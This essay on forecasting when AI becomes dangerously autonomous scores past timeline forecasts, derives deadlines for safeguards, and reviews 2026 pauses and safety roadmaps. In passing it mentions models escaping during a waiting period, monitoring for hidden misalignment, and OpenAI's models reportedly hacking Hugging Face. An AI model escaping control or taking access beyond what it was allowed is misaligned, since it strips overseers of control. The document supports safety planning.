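Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks that people are reacting too strongly to them (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of this compute. A model by Ryan Greenblatt predicts that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without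 any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli also doubts the productivity figures. Anthropic's staff reported working 12 times as fast with AI, and Tadepalli had earlier used a figure of 7 to explain most of the acceleration. But a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. That percentage is consistent with a team's speed growing with the square root of its size, since a team would then need 49 times as many people to work 7 times as fast. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

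The survey compares the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it doesn't measure the full effect of AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably higher, though not by much. Together, the two explanations give an acceleration of about 1.4 (1.24 times 1.1), which matches METR's figure for all developers but is well below the 1.9 measured in Anthropic's benchmark scores. Tadepalli's argument is still a good reason to doubt the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used as its filter. Any acceleration that comes from experimental compute will last only as long as the company can keep adding computing power that quickly.

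Another of Tadepalli's objections applies to superintelligence more than to automated research. METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research, so its report is not evidence about whether an AI that excels at research could quickly learn everything else. People who expect superintelligence much later often think a lack of data will hold back other fields. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about its speed and scale. Someone could agree that AI will automate most AI research and still expect it many years later than the AI Futures Project does.

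Giving some weight to a later forecast moves the late end of the range much more than the early end. Suppose a forecaster gives 85% weight to the worked example, including a possible change of pace, and 15% to a model whose median is late 2032. The 90th percentile moves from 48 months to about 71, while the 10th percentile moves from 6.4 months to 7.3. A forecaster can therefore take the late forecasts seriously without ruling out an early crossing.

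### Whether such models only return their authors' assumptions

In a 2025 critique of the model behind *AI 2027*, a physicist who writes as titotal argued that the model's structure had little evidence to support it and that its authors' choices largely determined the dates. One reader of a draft concluded that the model gave people no reason to expect a rapid acceleration unless they already expected one.

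One such choice was the threshold, the horizon needed for a superhuman coder. Lifland set it at ten years, and a co-author set it at a month and a half. In the worked example, Lifland's threshold would give a central estimate of 36 months, and the co-author's would give 11. Both thresholds were the honest views of informed people, but the model contained no data for choosing between them.

Titotal also objected to the shape of the curve. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before, with no uncertainty given for the 10%. Mowshowitz recounts in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that titotal started the model with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025. When doublings shrink at that rate, even infinitely many take only ten times as long as the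 first, so a much lower starting point adds little time. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes 36 doublings. If the threshold is 10 doublings beyond 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4 months from either starting point, the lower one adds only 14 months. The forecast therefore depended much more on the assumed 10% than on how capable AI was at the time.

Mowshowitz agrees that the forecast should have given the 10% a range, but replies that its curve was never meant to apply to horizons of nanoseconds. AI can't speed up research until it can do tasks that take at least a few minutes, so a curve that is wrong far below that level may still be accurate above it. Mowshowitz also argues that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that an explicit estimate with published reasons is more useful than none. More uncertainty would have made both early and late dates more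 likely, so it would not show that the forecast was too early.

Lifland checked titotal's draft for factual errors, agreed with some of its points but disagreed about method, and published a revised model that gave the 10% a range. The AI Futures Model, which followed in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before automation was complete. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence against that assumption. In August 2026 the forecasters also acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They said they had tried to choose inputs without looking at the results, except that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his inputs for it.

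The criticism is largely right, but it applies to any forecast of an event that has never happened, including the worked example, where judgments about the threshold and the real-world gap account for 73% of the variance. Readers can still use a model to find out which assumptions matter. When one reader changed the December 2025 version so that every doubling of the horizon was as hard as the one before, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved to 2042. For someone who disagrees with the original forecast, the most important question is therefore whether each doubling is easier than the last. In the worked example, a reader who thinks the threshold should be 500 hours can subtract 8 months from the central date, and one who expects the gap between tests and real work to be a doubling wider can add 4 months.

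## Checking the range against past forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast of dangerous autonomy until a model crosses the threshold. But the same forecasters have made shorter-term predictions about time horizons, benchmark scores and the speed of research, and many of these can now be checked. If their ranges for events a year away were too narrow, their ranges for more distant events probably are too. Broadly, they predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025 and slower progress than occurred in 2026.

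### Scoring a range

The simplest test is coverage, the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the outcome. For a good forecaster's 80% ranges, coverage should be about 80%. Coverage alone is easy to game, because someone who gives eight very wide ranges and two very narrow ones will also reach 80%.

The interval score penalises needless width as well as misses. Take a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its score, where lower is better, is

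score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the range)

For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so a miss is penalized ten times as heavily as the same amount of width. For a 60% range, it is penalized five times as heavily. With these weights, forecasters do best by reporting the range they believe. Raising the upper limit u by a small amount δ always adds δ to the width penalty, and reduces the miss penalty by (2/α) × δ whenever the outcome lies above u. The increase equals the expected reduction when the chance of an outcome above u is α/2, so forecasters should set the upper limit there.

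In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median in case the recent trend was faster. By November, the best models METR had measured had horizons of about 40 hours, the upper limit of the range. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, was released in early September, so if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a model released in mid-November would have reached about 65 hours.

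The table scores Cotra's range against a wider one with the same centre, measuring width and misses in doublings.

| Longest horizon at the end of 2026 | Score for 15 to 40 hours | Score for 8 to 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 65 hours | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 hours | 8.0 | 5.5 |

Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is log2(40/15), or 1.4, doublings wide. An outcome of 65 hours is 0.7 doublings above the upper limit, which adds a penalty of 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 to the score. The wider range scores better if the outcome is above about 51 hours.

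Measurement error makes the result uncertain. If the true horizon is 80 hours, twice METR's figure, Cotra's score is 6.4 instead of 1.4. METR's suite at the time was also unreliable above 16 hours, where almost all of Cotra's range lay.

### Predictions for 2025 that were too fast

*AI 2027* contained many numerical predictions that could be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how far each measure had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move by the same date. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

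The results behind the average vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

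The grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories of prediction, which gave 58 to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. By July 2026 they had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%. Some of the August rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when SWE-bench progress was slow.

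A grade of this kind can be converted into a date. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 21/0.65 = 32 months, until about December 2027. But Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 at the time, later than in the scenario, so the low grade doesn't show that Lifland's range was too narrow.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions about the year's AI results. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score for the end of 2025, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

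Ryan Greenblatt had also expected more from 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress fairly compelling. Companies were greatly increasing their reinforcement learning, and Greenblatt had thought 50% horizons might reach 8 hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. Horizons were doubling every 135 days, faster than the historical 210, but without the large jumps Greenblatt had considered plausible. Greenblatt therefore cut the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

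The period covered by Anthropic's official forecast is not quite over. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* quotes the company's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model was not close to replacing the company's research staff. However, judges could disagree about whether the forecast came true, because proving famous theorems might count towards meeting the definition of "powerful AI".

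### Predictions for 2026 that were too slow

After lowering expectations in August 2025, Greenblatt predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's later suite, so 13 months at that pace would have brought the best models to about 18 hours. Their actual horizon was about 40 hours, 1.2 doublings above the forecast.

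A range based only on uncertainty in the doubling time would have missed the outcome here. With a 20% standard deviation on the 170-day doubling time, the 80% range is 12 to 27 hours. Also allowing for a measurement error of one doubling at each end widens it to between 5 and 67 hours, which contains the outcome. Greenblatt then reversed course, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, about twice the previous figure.

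Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 did better than the one for time horizons. Cotra had given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August, Cotra graded them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably done only one, writing a mathematics research paper. It had found publishable results, but several people told Cotra they doubted it could explain them well enough to write the paper.

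Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected. If Cotra's probabilities were well calibrated, we would expect AI to complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and the count was already close to that in August. The probabilities may therefore turn out to be accurate even though the pace surprised Cotra. Cotra also chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

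The error in *Think Fast* was larger. The paper used data up to April 2026, and its median forecast was that horizons without written reasoning would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A model had apparently reached a level forecast to be years away by September, only five months later, when the researchers put GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Their estimate was in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

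The size of the miss depends on how one treats the benchmarks that Astra had almost solved. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a horizon of 9 minutes if they are left out. The median across the 16 benchmarks that could be fitted separately was only 2 to 3 minutes, no better than GPT-5.5's overall horizon of 3 minutes. These figures are probably too low, because they exclude the tasks on which Astra did best. Most reasonable versions of the estimate still put Astra past 7 minutes more than a year earlier than forecast.

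The speed of research surprised the AI Futures Project. In August 2026, the agreement between its three methods had made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in the forecast. Less than three months later, AI was estimated to be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's aggressive distribution. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although reality had lagged behind the scenario on most other measures.

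If the true figure is 1.7, this was a serious miss. But METR's range extends down to 1.2, which would have been much less surprising. A forecaster who tracks 25 independent quantities should also expect about one surprise that had only a 4% chance.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues the influential forecasts are still much too fast. Naam compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At 80% success, the time horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

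A factor of 33 is about five doublings, well above the range of −0.5 to 3.5 suggested earlier for the gap between tests and real work. Since 80% horizons are sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks, the figure is only weak evidence about the gap at 50% success. It is still a good reason to widen the late side of a forecast whose threshold requires reliable work inside a company. It also means that the same person can underestimate how fast test horizons will grow while overestimating progress in useful work.

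### How far a forecast should move

A forecaster's revisions offer another way to check the range before the event happens. The AI Futures Project's dates first moved later in December 2025, when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* introduced a new model. Lifland's median went from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone. The project's subsequent updates moved the dates earlier.

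| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 or earlier |

By November, both expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

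Changing a forecast is no fault in itself, but there is a limit to how much a well-calibrated forecaster should expect to change it. Such a forecaster cannot predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who could would make it now. Successive revisions are therefore uncorrelated and average zero, so their squares add:

starting variance = expected sum of squared revisions + expected variance remaining

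Variance cannot be negative, so the expected sum of squared revisions cannot exceed the starting variance. In the worked example, the standard deviation before adding a change of pace was 11.7 months, which gives a variance of about 137. If a forecaster typically moves the date by 6 months each quarter, the squared revisions add up to about 144 in a year, which is more than the starting variance.

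A single revision to Cotra's horizon forecast exceeded the movement that its original range allowed for. The January forecast's 60% range of 15 to 40 hours corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings, or a variance of 0.7. Seven weeks later, in March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from 24 to 100 hours is 2.1 doublings, which gives a squared change of 4.2, six times the starting variance. Either the January range was too narrow or the March revision was too large. Both seem partly true, since the best measured models were at about 40 hours in November.

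Greenblatt's probabilities, by contrast, moved well within the limit. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is 0.19 for the initial 25%. The probability fell to 15% and then rose to nearly 30%, giving squared changes of 0.01 and about 0.02. Together these are only about a sixth of the initial variance.

For Kokotajlo, the early side of the August forecast looks too narrow. Over about seven months, the median had moved earlier by about 18 months and then by another 7, and the squares of these revisions add up to 373. In August the 10th percentile was 10 months before the median, which in a normal distribution means a standard deviation of about 8 months and a variance of about 61. At the previous rate, the squared revisions would add up to that variance in little more than a month. The late side was much wider, so the forecast as a whole didn't break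 the rule, but both revisions had been towards earlier dates.

One version of the rule for medians holds for a distribution of any shape. The chance that a forecaster's median will later move to the current 10th percentile or earlier can be at most 20%. After such a move, the event has at least a 50% chance of happening by the old 10th percentile. If the move had more than a 20% chance, the event's chance of happening by that date would exceed the 10% the forecaster now gives it.

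In August, Lifland's 10th percentile for an Automated Coder was June 2027. By November, Lifland thought the harder milestone would probably arrive by the end of 2027, so the new median for an Automated Coder must have been close to the old 10th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should make a shift that large at most about one time in five. When such a shift follows a move of more than a year in the other direction, the forecaster has reason to widen the range as well as shift it.

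### Why the record is so thin

These cases are far fewer than they appear, because one surprise can cause many misses. Faster progress in 2026 contributed to the errors of Cotra, Greenblatt, the *Think Fast* researchers and the AI Futures Project. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8, and even a thousand would be worth no more than 2. Distinguishing ranges that contain the outcome 80% of the time from ranges that contain it 60% of the time takes about 35 independent forecasts. Even with ten independent forecasts, someone whose 80% ranges are perfectly calibrated has a 12% chance of catching six outcomes or fewer.

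The published record is also selective. Cotra reviewed the horizon forecast ten months early because it already looked wrong, and people are less likely to write a post about a forecast that is on track.

We can't conclude that these forecasters lean early or late, because their errors in 2025 and 2026 went in opposite directions. Relying on 2025 alone would have meant moving every date later, as Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project did shortly before progress outpaced their forecasts. Moving the dates earlier because of 2026 alone would be just as poorly justified. The errors support widening the range more than shifting its centre.

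Over periods of about a year or less, forecasts of horizons mostly missed by between one and two doublings. The worked example, which allows for a change of pace, gives the horizon one year ahead a standard deviation of nearly 2 doublings, so errors of that size fall inside its 80% range. A range based only on the 20% error in the doubling time would extend less than one doubling in either direction and would have excluded most of these errors.

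None of these forecasts tests the two largest sources of error in the example, the threshold and the gap between tests and real work. A forecast of a benchmark score or time horizon can be checked without showing how capable a model has to be to be dangerously autonomous. Developers who test each new model on their staff's past projects could first predict how many it will complete, which would start a record of how well forecasts account for the gap.

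## Planning for the early tail

A developer that relies on an inability argument needs other safeguards in place by the crossing date, and has to choose a completion date for them while the forecast still spans several years. If the safeguards are finished on the median date, they have an even chance of being late. If finishing late would do more harm than finishing early, the developer should aim for a date before the median, and how far before depends on the ratio of the two harms.

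### Choosing a date from two costs

Let r be the date the safeguards are ready, and F(r) the probability that the crossing has happened by then. Each month the safeguards are ready before the crossing adds a loss of c_early, for instance from salaries and slower research. Each month without safeguards after the crossing adds a loss of c_late.

Suppose the developer puts r off by a month. If the crossing has not happened by then, which has probability 1 − F(r), the delay saves c_early. If it has happened, the delay costs another c_late. Putting r off is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

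c_early × (1 − F(r)) = c_late × F(r)

Solving for F(r) gives the share of the forecast that should lie before the completion date:

F(r) = c_early / (c_early + c_late)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, because a newspaper seller who doesn't know the day's demand faces the same trade-off. The median is the right deadline only when being a month late is as bad as being a month early. If being late is 19 times as bad, the developer should be ready by the 5th percentile, which is about 3 months away in the worked example.

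| Cost of a month late ÷ cost of a month early | Be ready by | Without a change of pace | With a change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th percentile | 23 months | 22 months |
| 3 | 25th percentile | 15 months | 13 months |
| 9 | 10th percentile | 8 months | 6 months |
| 19 | 5th percentile | 3 months | 3 months |
| 99 | 1st percentile | Now | Now |

The last row says "now" because the example gives a 2 to 3% chance that a model has already passed the threshold.

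Planning for the median can be a poor choice when being late is much worse than being early. In the example without a change of pace, a developer who plans for the median averages 4.7 months of earliness and 4.7 months of lateness across all the crossing dates. Planning for the 5th percentile raises the average earliness to 19.5 months but cuts the average lateness to about a week. If each month of lateness counts as 19 months of earliness, the weighted total falls from 93 months to 24.

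A ratio of 19 could arise if the safeguards cost $50 million a month and each month without them after the crossing carried a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss would then be $1 billion a month. Going without safeguards would save $50 million, so c_late would be $950 million, or 19 times c_early. Nobody can measure the 0.1%, though, and if it were 1% the ratio would be 199.

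The rule also depends on the early tail, the least tested part of any forecast. In August, Lifland and colleagues' forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred in November, so a developer planning for the 5th percentile would have left it out.

There is a reasonable case against planning too heavily around early dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines how governments and companies should use forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. It warns that people can justify almost any precaution by arguing that acting too late would do more harm than acting too early. The harm from acting early is also easy to underestimate because it is spread out and delayed. For example, rules that arrive too soon can favour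 large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the research that people never started.

Stating the ratio lets others see the assumption and dispute it, though it doesn't remove this problem. Calculating a separate ratio for each safeguard also helps. Sarma and colleagues point out that the ability to test AI systems is valuable no matter when advanced AI arrives. Its c_early is therefore close to zero, which under the rule means building it now. Stopping a training run has a much higher c_early, so the developer should be willing to wait for a later percentile. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the formula. They would base security measures on the shorter plausible timelines but let policies on retraining workers respond to observed job losses, provided that governments build the programmes in advance.

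The rule gives a date by which the safeguards should be ready, so work on them has to start earlier. If that date is 3 months away and the safeguards take 6 months, the developer should have started 3 months ago. But unlike most people who use a forecast, the developer has some control over the event. It can postpone training the next model or restrict what its staff do with the current one.

### A warning level below the threshold

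Forecast dates can move by a year between updates, so a developer also needs a signal it can observe directly, such as a model crossing an early-warning threshold. This threshold is set far enough below the dangerous level of ability that safeguards can be ready before a model reaches that level.

Suppose the developer tests its best model every τ months and needs L months to install the safeguards. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level the day after a test. The developer finds out τ months later and finishes the safeguards L months after that. In the meantime the horizon doubles (τ + L)/D times, so the warning level has to be at least that many doublings below the threshold H*:

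warning level = H* / (k × 2^((τ + L)/D))

Here k allows for measurement error. With tests every 3 months, 6 months to install safeguards and a doubling time of 4 months, the buffer is 9/4 = 2.25 doublings, or a factor of 4.8. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, k is 2 and the full factor is about 9.5. For a threshold of 2,000 hours, the warning level is then about 210 hours, or a little over five working weeks. On the central estimate, the best models will go from 40 hours to 210 hours in about 10 months, and will reach 2,000 hours 13 months later.

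| Change to the assumptions | Buffer in doublings | Warning level | Expected wait for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 210 hours | 10 months |
| Tests every 6 months | 3 | 125 hours | 7 months |
| Safeguards take 12 months | 3.75 | 74 hours | 4 months |
| Doubling time of 2 months | 4.5 | 44 hours | Less than a month |
| Safeguards take 12 months, doubling time of 2 months | 7.5 | 5.5 hours | Already passed |

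The second row is realistic. Anthropic's risk reports come out every three to six months, according to AI News, and any time evaluators need to reach a verdict should also count towards τ.

A warning level can also become outdated. Suppose the developer sets it at 210 hours and the doubling time then falls from 4 months to 2. The 2.25 doublings now last 4.5 months instead of 9. If the measurements are accurate, the unused allowance for error adds 2 months, but the safeguards could still be 2.5 months late. The developer should recalculate the level whenever its estimate of D changes.

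All of these levels assume that H* is correct, although the threshold and the gap between tests and real work were the largest sources of error in the worked example. Combined with measurement error, they give a standard deviation of √(1² + 2² + 1.5²) = 2.7 doublings. To be 95% sure of a warning in time, the developer needs another 1.645 × 2.7 = 4.4 doublings on top of the 2.25. That puts the warning level at about 20 hours, which the best models have already passed. The 210-hour level suits a developer that is confident about its threshold, but one that is as uncertain as the worked example assumes should already be installing safeguards.

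### What has to be ready, and how long it takes

To replace an inability argument, a developer needs security, evidence about the model's aims, outside assessment, and someone with the authority to stop. Anthropic is unusual in publishing target dates for some of this work. The table combines the May and October versions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap (both Anthropic, 2026) with its archive of past goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026).

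| Goal | In place by | Due or finished | Time allowed or taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks on its own biological-weapons filters | February 2026 | Finished October 2026 | 7.5 months |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company | May 2026 | Due January 2027 | At least 8 months |
| Broad hardening of security | May 2026 | Due July 2027 | At least 14 months |
| Systematic checks of training and alignment | May 2026 | Due October 2026, then retired | No new date |
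| Policy proposal on outside evaluators | October 2026 | Due December 2026 | 2 months |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | October 2026 | Due January 2027 | 3 months |

Security takes the longest because an attacker needs only one weak point. It comes before most other safeguards because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's controls. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. Its deadline for hardening security is some months later, in July 2027. That is roughly the 11th percentile in the worked example with a change of pace, so by the cost rule it is the right date if being late is about 8 times as bad as being early. Anthropic's threshold differs from the example's, but a reader could make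 the same calculation with any forecast and judge whether the resulting ratio is high enough.

Plans also slip. Anthropic moved the first deadline for its most ambitious security research from mid-May to the end of September because it wanted the staff to work on more urgent hardening. Adding those four and a half months to the 6 months in the example would lower the warning level from 210 hours to 96. The same project shows why it helps to find out early which safeguards are feasible. In May, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done little on the matching physical security.

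Some safeguards are finished sooner than planned. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could build an automated system to find holes in its biological-weapons filters, but finished almost three months ahead of schedule. In all 24 comparisons, the system did at least as well as the best human attacker, and it took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the human contests.

#### Evidence about the model's aims

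Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of this evidence. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned (pursuing harmful aims) without its knowledge. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. The review and the tests apply only to particular models, so Anthropic has to repeat them for each new one. Anthropic acknowledges that the argument is limited because abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

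This is also the part of the plan without a date. In October, Anthropic retired its alignment goal while it considers which goals would work best. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routine checks of a sample of its training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A forecaster can't estimate L for a safeguard when nobody knows what would count as finished, and should assume that it will be late.

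#### Outside assessment and authority to stop

Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Arranging such access before a warning saves time, since METR's study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks on site.

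Even with access, outside investigators may not be able to reach a verdict. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. It is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that rival companies can copy what works and other scientists can judge the conclusions. A developer that waits for agreed standards before seeking assessment could still be waiting when its AI becomes dangerously autonomous.

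Authority to stop needs little technical work, but someone must have it in advance. OpenAI's came from a written policy that committed it to pausing development if a model reached its "Critical" level of risk, and it paused in August. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States government could already require companies to slow down, and could set up the rules quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that lets the government block both releases and internal use, under a defined procedure that keeps its decisions from being arbitrary. Passing such a law could easily take longer than installing any safeguard in the table.

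### Pauses and waiting periods in 2026

In August, OpenAI paused some of its work for safety reasons for the first time. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had judged its unreleased model Astra to be a critical cybersecurity risk. The company had also disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but said that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the hack. It paused two weeks of reinforcement learning that prepared models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Other work on Astra and cybersecurity had to wait for stricter security.

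Anthropic also slowed some of its training in late summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced longer measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and had restricted the internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

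Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public claim, if false, would probably provoke a whistleblower. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the training schedule.

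As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei regards this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency lengthen it.

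In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Model to estimate what each measure would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. This is equivalent to progress continuing at about 94% of its normal pace over the six weeks. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and each time delays that model's help in developing the next one. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions,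 and the estimate for the longer wait is based on the generous assumption that companies apply it to every small improvement.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could do Anthropic considerable commercial harm while barely changing when some company's model crosses the threshold. The delay gives Anthropic six more weeks to secure the delayed model, but only a few more days to prepare for dangerous autonomy in general.

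A waiting period also changes the early-warning calculation. If the danger is automated research, a wait of W months before the model does any research counts towards the time for installing safeguards, and the buffer shrinks to (τ + L − W)/D doublings. A 90-day wait would raise the warning level from 210 hours to about 350, and a 14-day wait would raise it to about 230. The wait doesn't help if the danger is that the model escapes, because the model already exists and could try to escape during the wait.

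OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, concerns later stages. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would agree on the limits and have to put safeguards in place before each step up. Each limit would need its own early-warning threshold, and companies would have to define a level of ability relative to people more precisely than they have defined their present thresholds.

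### False alarms, lost credibility and rivals

A developer that plans to have its safeguards ready by the 5th percentile of its forecast should expect, 19 times out of 20, to have them ready before AI systems become dangerously autonomous. People who judge the plan afterwards may call the early preparation a false alarm, even if it was the right decision.

Faulty tests add false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a model has reached the warning level, four tests a year give a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring a second, independent test cuts this to about 1%. If the second test takes a month, the delay is a quarter of the current doubling time. That delay is reasonable before a highly disruptive step such as halting research, but less disruptive steps can start without confirmation.

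People could also learn to ignore repeated alarms. Sarma and colleagues advise against using indicators as trip wires for automatic responses. AI has passed professional examinations and many benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single one. People also argue about what a threshold means once a model reaches it, as happened when METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

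OpenAI's August pause is a counterexample, since the company committed to a response in advance and then followed through. But the response was limited and the company set its own threshold, so the pause doesn't show that governments would act as reliably. A sensible compromise is to commit in advance to reassessing the situation, and to act automatically only in ways that are easy to undo. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, which is close to the 210-hour warning level.

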